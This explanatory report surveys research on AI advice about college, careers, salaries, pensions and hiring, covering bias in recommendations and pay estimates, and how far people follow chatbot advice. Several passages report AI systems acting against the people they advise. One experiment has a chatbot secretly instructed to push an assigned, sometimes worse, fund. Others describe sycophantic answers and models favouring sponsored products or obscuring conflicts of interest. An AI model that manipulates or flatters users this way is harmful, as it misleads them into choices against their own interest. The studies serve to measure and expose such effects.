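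Human advisers have achieved more lasting results. In *Increasing Degree Attainment Among Low-Income Students*, Barr and Castleman (2025) ran a randomised trial of Bottom Line, a programme that advises students from lower-income families. The programme significantly increased the share who earned a bachelor's degree, mainly by leading students to enrol at better colleges. The Northridge chatbot first contacted students after the university had admitted them, when it could do little to change where they enrolled.

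Bottom Line's advisers spend 10 to 15 hours with each student during the last year of high school, according to the American Economic Association. A school counsellor with 200 students, a quarter of them in their final year, would need 500 to 750 hours to do the same, or about 40 to 60% of a school year of 180 seven-hour days. An LLM could hold conversations of that length with every student at little cost, and unlike the text-message chatbots it can discuss which college to choose. But Shailya and colleagues found that LLMs' college recommendations depended on students' class and gender. To find out whether an LLM can match Bottom Line's results, researchers would have to give one to a random half of a group of applicants and record where all the applicants enrol and whether they graduate.

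## Where does AI career advice lean?

### Why career advice is hard to grade

Career advice is harder to test than college advice, because a trial of college advice can stop when the students graduate, while a career lasts decades. Someone who leaves teaching for software at 30 may earn less for five years and more for the next twenty, and a recession or a bad manager may matter more than the advice did. A randomised trial could get around not knowing how that person would have fared as a teacher, but the researchers would still have to decide what counts as success, since the same advice can raise pay and lengthen the working week.

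Users also differ in how much direction they want. Cheng and colleagues showed 52 US adults an analysis of their own chat histories, then asked how an AI system should respond to subjective personal questions. Twenty-four wanted an equal balance between instructions and help in reaching their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards help, and 6 leaned towards instructions. Seeing the analysis may have influenced those answers, because the most common personal request in the chats was for the model to make or approve a decision, a use participants had ranked only fourth when estimating their own habits. Graders could cite user preferences to justify rewarding either decisive or open-ended answers.

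Researchers measure which way the advice leans by counting the careers a model names when the user has given no hint, comparing the model's estimates with official records, or running paired tests.

### A tilt towards AI jobs and degrees

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested whether LLMs favour AI, the field that produced them. The January draft covered 17 models. A later revision covers 11 newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. The figures here come from the revision unless the text mentions the draft.

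In the first experiment, each model answered 100 questions such as "What are the top 5 career paths right now?" The questions gave no information about the person asking, and each model had to return a ranked list of five items without explanations. The researchers counted the items that mentioned AI, machine learning or a closely related term.

| Topic | Lists that include AI | Average position when included |
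|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 99% | 1.02 |
| Study | 99% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.74 |
| Investments | 41% | 1.32 |
| All topics | 75% | 1.23 |

Some of this pattern comes from the questions themselves. Several of the start-up questions asked for software ideas, where AI is an obvious answer, while investment questions about asset classes gave models little opportunity to recommend it. Every question asked for the best or most promising current options, and Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. A student who said she disliked mathematics might get a different list, but the experiment didn't test this.

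In the second experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues checked the models' pay estimates against 2,004 records from US applications for H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign specialists. Half the records had AI-related job titles, and the other half matched them on year, occupation, state, industry and official wage level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. All 11 models showed a gap, from 4.6 points in Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

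Matched jobs can still differ, so the researchers also swapped the titles within 495 pairs and kept every other detail the same. An AI-related title raised the pay estimate by 10.2% on average. The AI jobs in these pairs did pay more, but only by about 2.7%, judging from the published figures. For a job that pays $120,000, the AI title would add about $12,200 to the estimate, compared with a real difference of about $3,200.

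There are two reasons for caution. First, the swap replaced the whole title, which can also indicate seniority or specialism. Second, the paper's appendix describes the recorded salary as the prevailing wage, the official going rate that an H-1B employer must at least match. If employers exceed that rate more often for AI specialists, the models' estimates are closer to real pay than they appear. The 10.2% effect of the title doesn't depend on those records, but the claim that it is too large does.

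The third experiment asked how many degrees or other awards a college programme had conferred in a given year. It used 608 US records from 2022 to 2024, half for AI programmes and half for related computing programmes at similar institutions. The models also saw the previous year's total. Because 209 of the programmes had made no awards that year, an ordinary percentage error was impossible to calculate, so the researchers used:

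error = ln((1 + predicted awards) / (1 + actual awards))

If a model predicts 11 awards and the true number is 7, the ratio inside the logarithm is 12/8, or 1.5. This ratio was 28.5% higher for AI programmes than for the matched computing programmes, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 46%. Many AI programmes are new, which makes their awards harder to predict. Among programmes with a record for the previous year, the excess fell to 14.6% and was only just statistically significant. The number of awards reflects a programme's size, not whether its graduates find work, so this result matters less for career advice than the salary result.

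The January draft had a different third experiment, which examined the internal representations of 12 open-weight models (ones anyone can download). In these representations, "Artificial Intelligence" was closer than other subjects to general phrases about academic disciplines, including "The most disappointing academic discipline". The models may therefore name AI so often because they associate it with almost any question about fields of study, not because they associate it with success. Trabelsi and colleagues also suggest that enthusiastic training text and human raters' preference for ambitious answers could be causes, but they tested neither.

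### Could the recommendation be correct?

AI may be a good career choice for many people. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects (2026)* reports a hiring experiment with recruiters, which found that AI skills help applicants. But this doesn't show that applicants should move into AI, since an accountant can learn to use AI tools and remain an accountant.

Trabelsi and colleagues argue that their comparisons already allow for AI's real value, because they measure estimates against actual outcomes and similar non-AI cases. This argument is good when applied to the salary and degree estimates, but the lists of recommendations have no such benchmark. A model could overestimate AI salaries by 10% and still correctly rank AI first, if AI jobs pay better than the alternatives by a wider margin.

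Graduates' pay and employment would help to settle the question, but a simple comparison between subjects would mislead because students who choose AI are probably good at mathematics and might have earned well elsewhere. A fairer comparison would follow applicants who narrowly gained or missed a place on an oversubscribed AI course. Researchers could also test whether the recommendation changes when a model is given figures showing a fall in AI vacancies, or a description of a user unsuited to the work. If AI still tops the list, the recommendation does not depend on the user's prospects. A quicker test would be to run open-weight models from 2023 and check how the careers they recommend have fared since.

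### Salary advice for women and men

Nearly one in five employees ask a chatbot about pay, according to a survey by the pay-software company Payscale reported in *Even AI tools like ChatGPT think your employees should be making more* (DeRose, 2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* points out that asking colleagues about pay can be awkward and that informal networks spread pay information unequally. A chatbot can reduce that inequality only if it gives equally qualified people the same figure.

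Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked models what salary to request for a junior or senior post in Denver in five fields, such as law and engineering. The prompts they compared differed only in a sentence such as "I am a female" or "I am a migrant", and each was repeated 30 times. Across Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus, 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%) were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Where the figures differed, the suggested salaries were often substantially lower for women than for men, and mostly lower for refugees than for expatriates.

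When the researchers combined the traits with the highest and lowest average salary suggestions, a "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. Because they chose these extremes from their own results, the comparison shows how far the gaps can add up, not what a typical user would see. The Next Web (2025) illustrated the study with salaries suggested by OpenAI's o3, $280,000 for a woman and $400,000 for a man, but the paper does not list o3 among its models.

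Newer models show the gender gap too. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 queries to two models from 2026 (GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and two older ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B). The candidates differed only in first name and pronouns. All four models suggested higher salaries for men, by amounts ranging from $1,594 in Llama to $15,915 in Claude. The average gap was $5,820, but it depends heavily on how much weight each model gets. In an earlier round of 6,000 open-ended queries that stated the candidate's gender, the gap was $2,408.

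The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate. The odds of remote or hybrid work being ranked higher were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was almost the same. Stock options and relocation help ranked higher for men. Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with being a breadwinner or caregiver, and the models' gender differences correlated strongly with those ratings (an absolute rank correlation of 0.71).

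As with investment advice, one defence is that the models use gender to predict preferences, here for flexibility. Born and colleagues call this discrimination even if the prediction is right on average, because the prompts didn't mention children or preferences. The defence is even weaker for salary, since few people would prefer less money for the same job. Advising women to ask for a lower salary could make sense if employers react badly to women who ask for more, but a good adviser would explain that risk and let the candidate decide.

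The gap can shrink or reverse when the model has to infer who is asking. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) asked models identically worded salary questions, each after one of 8,011 real chatbot conversations. Llama 3 suggested slightly more to women than to men, while both Llama 3 and Qwen 3 suggested less to non-White than to White users. The largest average difference was just over $400. This result doesn't contradict Born and colleagues', because writing style is probably a weaker signal of gender than a name and the studies tested different models. It suggests that a chatbot could give more uneven advice if it remembers a user's name or gender from earlier conversations.

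### Job suggestions by gender and nationality

Early models varied their suggestions sharply by nationality. In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA to suggest jobs for a friend in the US who had just been laid off and might have to return to a named country. GPT-3.5 included software and engineering jobs in less than 15% of its answers for Mexican workers in all three versions of the prompt. For every other nationality, it included them in over 90% of its answers in two of the versions. It also suggested driving and warehouse work more often for men, by over 20 percentage points in two versions.

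*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 25 countries, four sets of pronouns and three languages, with 300,000 prompts to five small Llama models. The models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, were the least biased. Llama 3 8B Instruct spread its suggestions fairly evenly across countries and genders, while the version without that training often matched pronouns with stereotyped jobs. That is encouraging for ordinary users, although the salary tests found gaps in models with the same kind of training.

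Advice can also differ more subtly, in its wording. In an example from *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025), Llama 3 congratulated a man on his "impressive tenure" at the retailer Target and his leadership experience, and a woman on her "long-term commitment". One pair of answers proves little, but it illustrates a kind of difference that counting job titles would miss.

Equal treatment doesn't guarantee a wide range of suggestions. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), an LLM with neutral instructions wrote career essays about men and women and gave both groups stereotypically male occupations at the same rate, 67.5%. A paired test would find no gender gap in that figure, so it would miss the model's lean towards those occupations.

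### If millions of people get similar advice

The experiments measure what models recommend, but not whether those recommendations change how many people enter a field, so any such effect is conjecture. Cheng and colleagues say that relying on a few AI systems risks making decisions increasingly similar, but they did not measure this.

Suppose a field has 10,000 openings and 9,000 graduates a year, and 200,000 students who planned to study something else ask a chatbot for advice. If one in fifty switches to the field, it will have 13,000 graduates for the same 10,000 openings. The advice could be sound for any one of those students and still fail when 4,000 of them follow it. Newspapers and school counsellors can cause the same problem, but counsellors differ from one another. When the 11 models in Trabelsi and colleagues' test included AI in a list, they all ranked it near the top on average,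 with mean positions from 1.0 to 1.6.

Several things could prevent a glut. Universities limit places, employers may create more jobs when graduates are plentiful, and falling pay would eventually put students off. Many users may also ignore the advice, but the EAB survey of high school students suggests that AI already has some influence on which subjects they rule out.

AI is also changing the jobs that the models recommend. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030, but the model's advice rests mostly on text about earlier labour markets. Some of the careers at the top of these lists could be among the hardest to enter if AI takes over much of the routine work that junior programmers do, though demand for graduates in those fields could rise if cheaper software leads companies to commission much more of it. A chatbot can't predict which will happen, so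 it would help the student more to describe both possibilities and suggest courses that keep other careers open.

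## Do people follow AI advice when it is bad for them?

A wrong or biased answer does harm only if someone acts on it. To measure how much people act on advice, researchers randomly assign participants different advice and compare their choices. Investment decisions suit this method because the choices are amounts of money and because researchers can design a choice in which one option is better for everybody.

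### Two recommendations for one pension

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Each participant divided a hypothetical balance among 11 products, using a table of past returns and risk. They then saw an AI system's recommended portfolio next to their own and could change their choices. A bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20) depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation, so participants had a reason to care about both risk and return.

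The recommendations came from two OpenAI models, which Choi and colleagues queried in spring 2024 with the same product table. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio put 60% into high-risk products, and GPT-4o's put in 20%. Each participant saw one of the two at random, without the model's name. Each portfolio was its model's most common answer, but GPT-4 Turbo gave its portfolio in only 32 of 100 attempts and GPT-4o in 16 of 100. The risk a saver is told to take can therefore vary between models, and even between attempts with the same model.

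Pass-through is the share of the difference between two recommendations that appears in people's final choices. If the recommendations are 40 percentage points apart and pass-through is 37%, the final choices will be about 15 points apart (0.37 × 40). To measure this across all 11 products at once, Choi and colleagues placed each portfolio on a scale between the two recommendations:

a(p) = (r_A − r_C) · (p − r_C) / ‖r_A − r_C‖²

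Here p is the list of 11 percentages in a portfolio, r_A is the aggressive recommendation and r_C is the conservative one. The formula gives 0 for the conservative recommendation, 1 for the aggressive one and 0.5 for a portfolio halfway between them. Adjusted for people's starting portfolios, the two groups' final scores differed by 0.368 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). For high-risk products alone, the groups differed by 13.7 points out of a possible 40.

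Most of the 400 participants compromised between their original portfolio and the recommendation they saw. Overall, 81% changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. Those who made changes moved about halfway on average (a weight of advice of 0.51). The average was 0.41 when people who changed nothing were included.

The aggressive recommendation raised the expected annual return of the final portfolios by 1.2 percentage points and their volatility by 2.1 points, compared with the conservative one. It made no detectable difference to the Sharpe ratio, which measures reward per unit of risk by dividing the return above that of a risk-free investment by the volatility.

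Neither recommendation was plainly bad, so the experiment measures how strongly advice influences people, not whether they can recognise bad advice. But the recommendations did not account for when employees planned to stop work, and an extra 14 points in high-risk products would be a mistake for some of them, such as one who plans to stop in three years.

Half of the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommended portfolio. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

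Some people resisted the advice because they wrongly thought their own portfolio was better. After the task, 27% said that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true for only 3%. Those who were wrong had moved 14% of the way towards the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. Because they were asked after deciding, some may have been justifying their choice.

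### A chatbot with a fund to promote

For Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, the aim was a choice with one right answer. Participants in the role of investors received 100 units of play money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to put into an index fund each time. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. The payout was:

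(amount invested per period − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth

Both funds grew at the same rate. Before growth, someone who invested 50 units per period kept 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 with Fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 with Fund B. Someone who invested 100 kept 89.2 with Fund A and 91.2 with Fund B. Fund A was better for anyone who invested up to 66 units and Fund B for anyone who invested more, regardless of the market or the person's attitude to risk.

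The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, which picked the better fund in 99% of 1,000 trial runs when prompted to. In the experiment, Greubel and colleagues instead told it to promote one of the two funds, which they assigned at random, and let it find its own arguments. Some investors saw a neutral "AI advisor". Others saw a chatbot from their bank and read that the bank, played by another participant, could earn a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. A third group talked to a human adviser who would earn £2.50 if the investor chose the assigned fund. The final sample of 3,700 people consisted of 2,300 investors and 1,400 people who played banks or advisers.

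Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. With advice, the shares were:

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human, no financial background required | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Human, professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Among investors who put in more than 66 units, 88% chose the right fund without advice, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted the wrong one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that some of these investors may have followed the familiar rule of choosing the lower management fee, which happened to be right for the amount they had invested. People who follow a rule without knowing why it works are less able to tell when advice against it is wrong. Investors who put in less gained the most from good advice. Only 28% of them chose the right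 fund on their own, compared with 74% with the neutral chatbot and 86% with the bank's.

Greubel and colleagues had expected the bank's financial interest to make investors more sceptical, but the two chatbots were about equally persuasive. Investors learned from the disclosure that the bank might profit from their choice, but not which fund would earn it the bonus. A warning that named the fund might have worked better.

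The lay advisers lowered the share of good choices by 15 percentage points, compared with 29 for the chatbots. Professional advisers lowered it by 25 points, and the difference between them and the chatbots was not statistically significant. Only 200 investors took part in the version with professionals, too few to show whether a chatbot does more harm than a professional with the same incentive.

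People sent about as many messages to the chatbots as to the human advisers, so longer conversations don't explain the chatbots' greater success. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbots' conversations as more persuasive, at 6.2 out of 9 compared with 4.7, and in one analysis these ratings accounted for most of the difference in success. A model may favour its own style of writing, but using Claude Haiku 4.5, from a different company, as the rater produced similar results. Investors may also have given an argument more weight because it came from an AI system, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the quality of the arguments.

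The main weakness is that the investors had little at stake. According to the payment formula, choosing the worse fund cost them less than 10p on average, even at the investment amounts where the choice mattered most. Few people would check fees carefully for so little money. Someone choosing a real pension fund has much more reason to check, but real fees are also harder to compare. The people who got bad advice in the experiment hardly noticed, rating the neutral chatbot's advice 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

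### Advisers and advertisers before chatbots

Financial advisers had conflicts of interest long before chatbots existed. Greubel and colleagues review earlier work, including research by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, who found that insurance agents on commission recommended products that were strictly worse for the customer.

Automated services have had similar conflicts of interest. In 2022 the broker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about its robo-adviser, a service that builds and manages a portfolio automatically. The service charged no advisory fee, but it kept part of each client's portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. The SEC said Schwab's internal data showed that, under most market conditions, holding this cash would make clients earn less while taking the same risk. Schwab neither admitted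 nor denied the findings.

The conflict in that case came from a default setting. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare robo-advisers with ad blockers, recommender systems and spam filters, and argue that technical choices such as defaults often determine whose interests software serves. Schwab's clients could at least see the cash on their statements. A chatbot's operator can create a conflict through a hidden instruction, as Greubel and colleagues did, and the resulting sales pitch will differ in every conversation. This is harder to do with older banking assistants. Bank of America's Erica, for example, which had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, gives predefined responses.

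Advertising could create another conflict of interest. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said that they would not influence its answers. Greubel and colleagues cite two studies of chatbots with commercial incentives. Wu and colleagues found that such incentives can lead LLMs to favour more expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict of interest. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that persuasive chatbots led more people to choose sponsored products, and that openly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. Their result makes it less likely that the bank's disclosure failed only because its wording was vague.

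Herweg told the University of Bayreuth (2026) that transparency about the use of AI is not enough, and called for monitoring and audits. Leaving aside what the law already requires, he and his co-authors propose a simple check. A firm should not recommend a product that always pays less than another with the same benefits, unless it records a reason specific to the client. This check would have stopped the bad advice in their experiment, but it would not stop a recommendation that is merely too risky for the client, because a risky portfolio does better than a safe one in some years.

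### Advice about health, careers and relationships

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, participants were asked two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. The advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with a casual conversation.

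Much of the advice may have been sensible, so the 75% is not a rate of overreliance. It may also be higher than the share of people the chatbot influenced, because someone who already planned to update their CV can truthfully report following advice to do so. The lower figure for serious problems suggests that people become more careful as the stakes rise, although advice about serious problems is also often harder to carry out within two weeks.

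The well-being result is also hard to interpret for career advice, because two weeks is long enough to apply for a job but seldom long enough to start one and find out whether it was a good choice. The trial is better evidence that a single conversation rarely changes how people feel than that AI career advice is useless.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real incentives after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and stated their opinions more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

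One possible reason is that people have settled views about giving to charity, but few have them about fund fees. Investment experiments do find that people act on AI advice. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 participants, who were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

### Novices follow more, experienced tutors less

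In education, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether expertise protects people from bad advice in *AI Knows Best?*. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants without tutor training to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise is specific and refers to the student's effort, so "good job" is not enough. Everyone completed a short training module first.

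Each person judged 20 examples without AI and 20 with each of four versions of an AI assistant based on GPT-4. Chen and colleagues chose the examples so that the AI suggestion was wrong for four of every 20. They report overreliance of 74% among the novices and 66% among the tutors, and underreliance of 13% and 20%. These averages include the round without AI, in which nobody could rely on it. Separating that round from the others gives a clearer picture:

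| Share of wrong answers | Novices | Tutors |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggestion wrong | 80% | 70% |
| Comparable examples, no AI | 54% | 52% |
| AI suggestion right | 11% | 18% |
| Comparable examples, no AI | 22% | 25% |

More than half of the examples the AI got wrong were ones people got wrong anyway. Wrong suggestions raised the novices' error rate by about 26 percentage points and the tutors' by about 18. Correct suggestions helped the novices more than the tutors.

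Someone who always followed the assistant would have got 80% of the answers right. With AI help, the novices averaged about 76% and the tutors 72%, so the novices did better overall even though they overrelied more. This happened because the assistant was usually right. If it had been right only half of the time, the tutors' scepticism would have been an advantage.

The tutors had only modestly more experience than the novices. Their average age was 22, and without AI they were no better at the task. They were confident enough to overrule the assistant, but their own judgments weren't accurate enough for this to improve their results. A financial planner with 20 years' experience may be better at knowing when to disagree, but this experiment can't show whether that's true.

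### Explanations, stated uncertainty and deciding first

Explanations often make people agree with AI advice more, even though checking the reasoning should help them catch errors. In the tutoring experiment, adding a written explanation increased overreliance and reduced underreliance. When the suggestion was bad, for example, the tutors answered wrongly 75% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 66% of the time if they saw only the suggestion. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not change significantly, but people took 10 to 12 seconds per example instead of 6 or 7. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's message had no significant effect on reliance.

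*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) found that people were no more likely to follow ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma when it came with reasons. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser. They suggest that people use advice as an easy way out of a dilemma, in which case the reasons hardly matter. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice with bad justifications. Both results can be right if a poor reason puts people off and a plausible one adds little. In that case, explanations from LLMs would do little to stop people from following bad advice, because they usually sound plausible even when the advice is wrong.

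Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. On difficult mazes, people followed wrong advice less often when the explanations made mistakes easy to see. For a money question, the equivalent would be a fee calculation with every step shown or a link to the official tax rate, whereas a paragraph on the merits of diversification would give the user nothing to check.

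A chatbot could also indicate how certain its answers are. In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from an imitation AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. But Ibrahim and colleagues note that LLMs can't yet express uncertainty reliably and often state falsehoods as confidently as facts. If a chatbot hedged every answer, users couldn't tell which ones were doubtful and might reject good advice.

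Making people decide before they see the advice has had better results, though the main test was in nutrition. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would make meals healthier, with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to make a choice before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Together these designs reduced overreliance compared with immediately showing a suggestion and an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. People liked these designs less, so a company that competes for users has little reason to adopt them.

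Everyone in the Korean pension experiment also chose a portfolio before seeing the recommendation, which may be one reason they moved only part of the way toward it. Choi and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first, so they could not test this. Users can do the same by writing down their own answer before they ask a chatbot. It is probably better to leave that answer out of the question, since LLM answers tend to match a user's leanings.

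Adding a human adviser can make people rely more on AI advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me (2025)* describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank, whose customers received investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a banker who had the final say. Customers followed the advice more when a banker was involved. HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, attributes this to greater comfort with the decision and reports that the bankers did not necessarily make the advice worse. Following the advice more is useful if the advice is good. But a customer reassured by the banker may be less likely to notice an error the banker has missed, and human reviewers do miss errors, as when recruiters follow biased recommendations.

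Developers can also make models less sycophantic. Cheng, who studies how people ask chatbots for advice, told Stanford (2026) that flattering advice may leave people less able to handle difficult conversations. Cheng's team has modified models to reduce sycophancy, and found that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. A more critical model might ask whether a dull job is really the problem before it endorses a resignation. The interview gives no figures for how users' decisions changed.

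### Conversations that correct financial misconceptions

The persuasive power that led people to choose the worse fund can also correct their mistakes. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, April 2026) reports three experiments with full-time US workers. Participants rated their agreement, from −100 to 100, with ten common misconceptions about subjects such as using past performance to predict markets, the benefits of diversification and hidden costs. They did not know that the statements were false. Each participant then explained why they believed the statement they had rated highest. In the first experiment, they discussed that statement with GPT-4o, prompted with finance professors' reasoning on the subject.

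Participants' agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than their agreement with a neutral statement they had also discussed with a chatbot. This comparison is needed because people who first answer near the top of a scale tend to give lower answers the second time. The change was still present ten days later. On average, participants ended up near zero, so the conversations more often left them unsure about the misconception than convinced them of the opposite.

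The second experiment tested whether talking about a belief is enough to correct it. Ross and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot with instructions to change their mind, a chatbot with instructions only to discuss the belief, a text box in which they wrote down their own reasons, or an unrelated task. Compared with the unrelated task, the persuading chatbot reduced belief by 49 points. The discussing chatbot had no detectable effect on the average, but it made some people more certain. The share who moved at least five points further towards the misconception was:

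| Activity | Share who became more certain |
|---|---|
| Unrelated task | 10.8% |
| Writing down their own reasons | about 20% |
| Discussing the belief with the chatbot | 27.6% |

Putting a belief into words seems to strengthen it, and a conversation partner who doesn't object may strengthen it further. GPT-4o was also inconsistent about the facts. When Ross and colleagues asked it to rate each misconception five times, its average ratings showed agreement with several of them. Newer models may be more accurate, but a model that can identify a belief as false can still fail to challenge it.

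The 49-point estimate is probably somewhat too high. Ross and colleagues excluded 24% of the people in the persuasion group but no more than 5% in any other group, mainly because only the persuasion group had to send at least three relevant messages. People who lost interest in the argument or disliked it were therefore more likely to be excluded. The estimate of 27.6% doesn't have this problem, since almost everyone in the discussion group remained.

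In the third experiment, a chatbot that matched its explanations to the participant's financial knowledge reduced belief by about 54 points. One that explained things too simply reduced it by only about half as much, and participants found it less competent and less convincing. Arguments above the participant's level worked about as well as matched ones. Simplifying answers for people assumed to know little, as some LLMs did for poorer students, could therefore make them trust the chatbot less as well as learn less from it.

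These results all concern beliefs, and nobody checked whether the participants changed their investments. Someone who no longer believes that last year's best fund will do best again may still own it. Users could try to get the same benefit by asking a chatbot to argue against what they believe, which is close to the instruction that worked. But Ross and colleagues wrote that instruction themselves, and people are least likely to ask for a counter-argument when they are sure they are right.

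## Do hiring models treat equal applicants equally?

AI can affect a job search before the person applies. Advertising software picks who sees a vacancy, and even a neutral advert can reach an uneven audience. In a field test published in 2019, Lambrecht and Tucker found that an advert for science and technology careers reached fewer women than men because other advertisers paid more to reach young women. Recruiters also search résumé databases, where software ranks the results by how well they match the job description. Once applications arrive, other tools score them, and some employers use AI to assess online games or recorded interviews. According to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies automate some part of hiring.

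Employers can interview only a few applicants, so they reject most of them in the early stages. The positions studied in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) drew an average of 2,404 applications each. An employer that interviews 20 applicants for such a position rejects more than 99% before meeting anyone. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) points out that an interview can expose a weak candidate whom the software passed, but a good candidate whom it rejected is not considered again.

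### Résumés that differ only in the name

Researchers first ran paired tests of hiring on human employers. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported answering job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under White-sounding names and some under Black-sounding ones. Résumés with White-sounding names got callbacks about 9.7% of the time, 50% more often than the 6.5% for those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms and reported in 2022 that the callback gap was about 2 percentage points and varied widely between employers.

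*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested for bias in résumé search. The models turned each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and ranked the résumés by how close they came to the description. Across more than three million comparisons, White names came out ahead in 85.1% of cases and Black names in 8.6%, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. Black men's names did worst. These percentages don't measure how far ahead a group came.

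In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions and added a random name. With so many résumés, the gender and racial groups were equally qualified on average, although individual résumés were not matched in pairs.

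| Group | GPT-3.5 score compared with White men | Chance of scoring 80 or more, compared with White men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.30 equals about one Black man in 17 scoring five points lower. A drop that size changes the outcome only for applicants near the cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, about 35% of all applicants would have passed. If the four groups were the same size, the pass rates would have been about 33% for Black men and 36% for Black women. That is a ratio of 0.91, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. An audit that compared applicants only by race would also have missed most of the problem, because Black women's higher scores nearly cancelled out Black men's lower ones.

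An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. All five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men below White men, according to the team's summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025).

### When the wording of the advert changes

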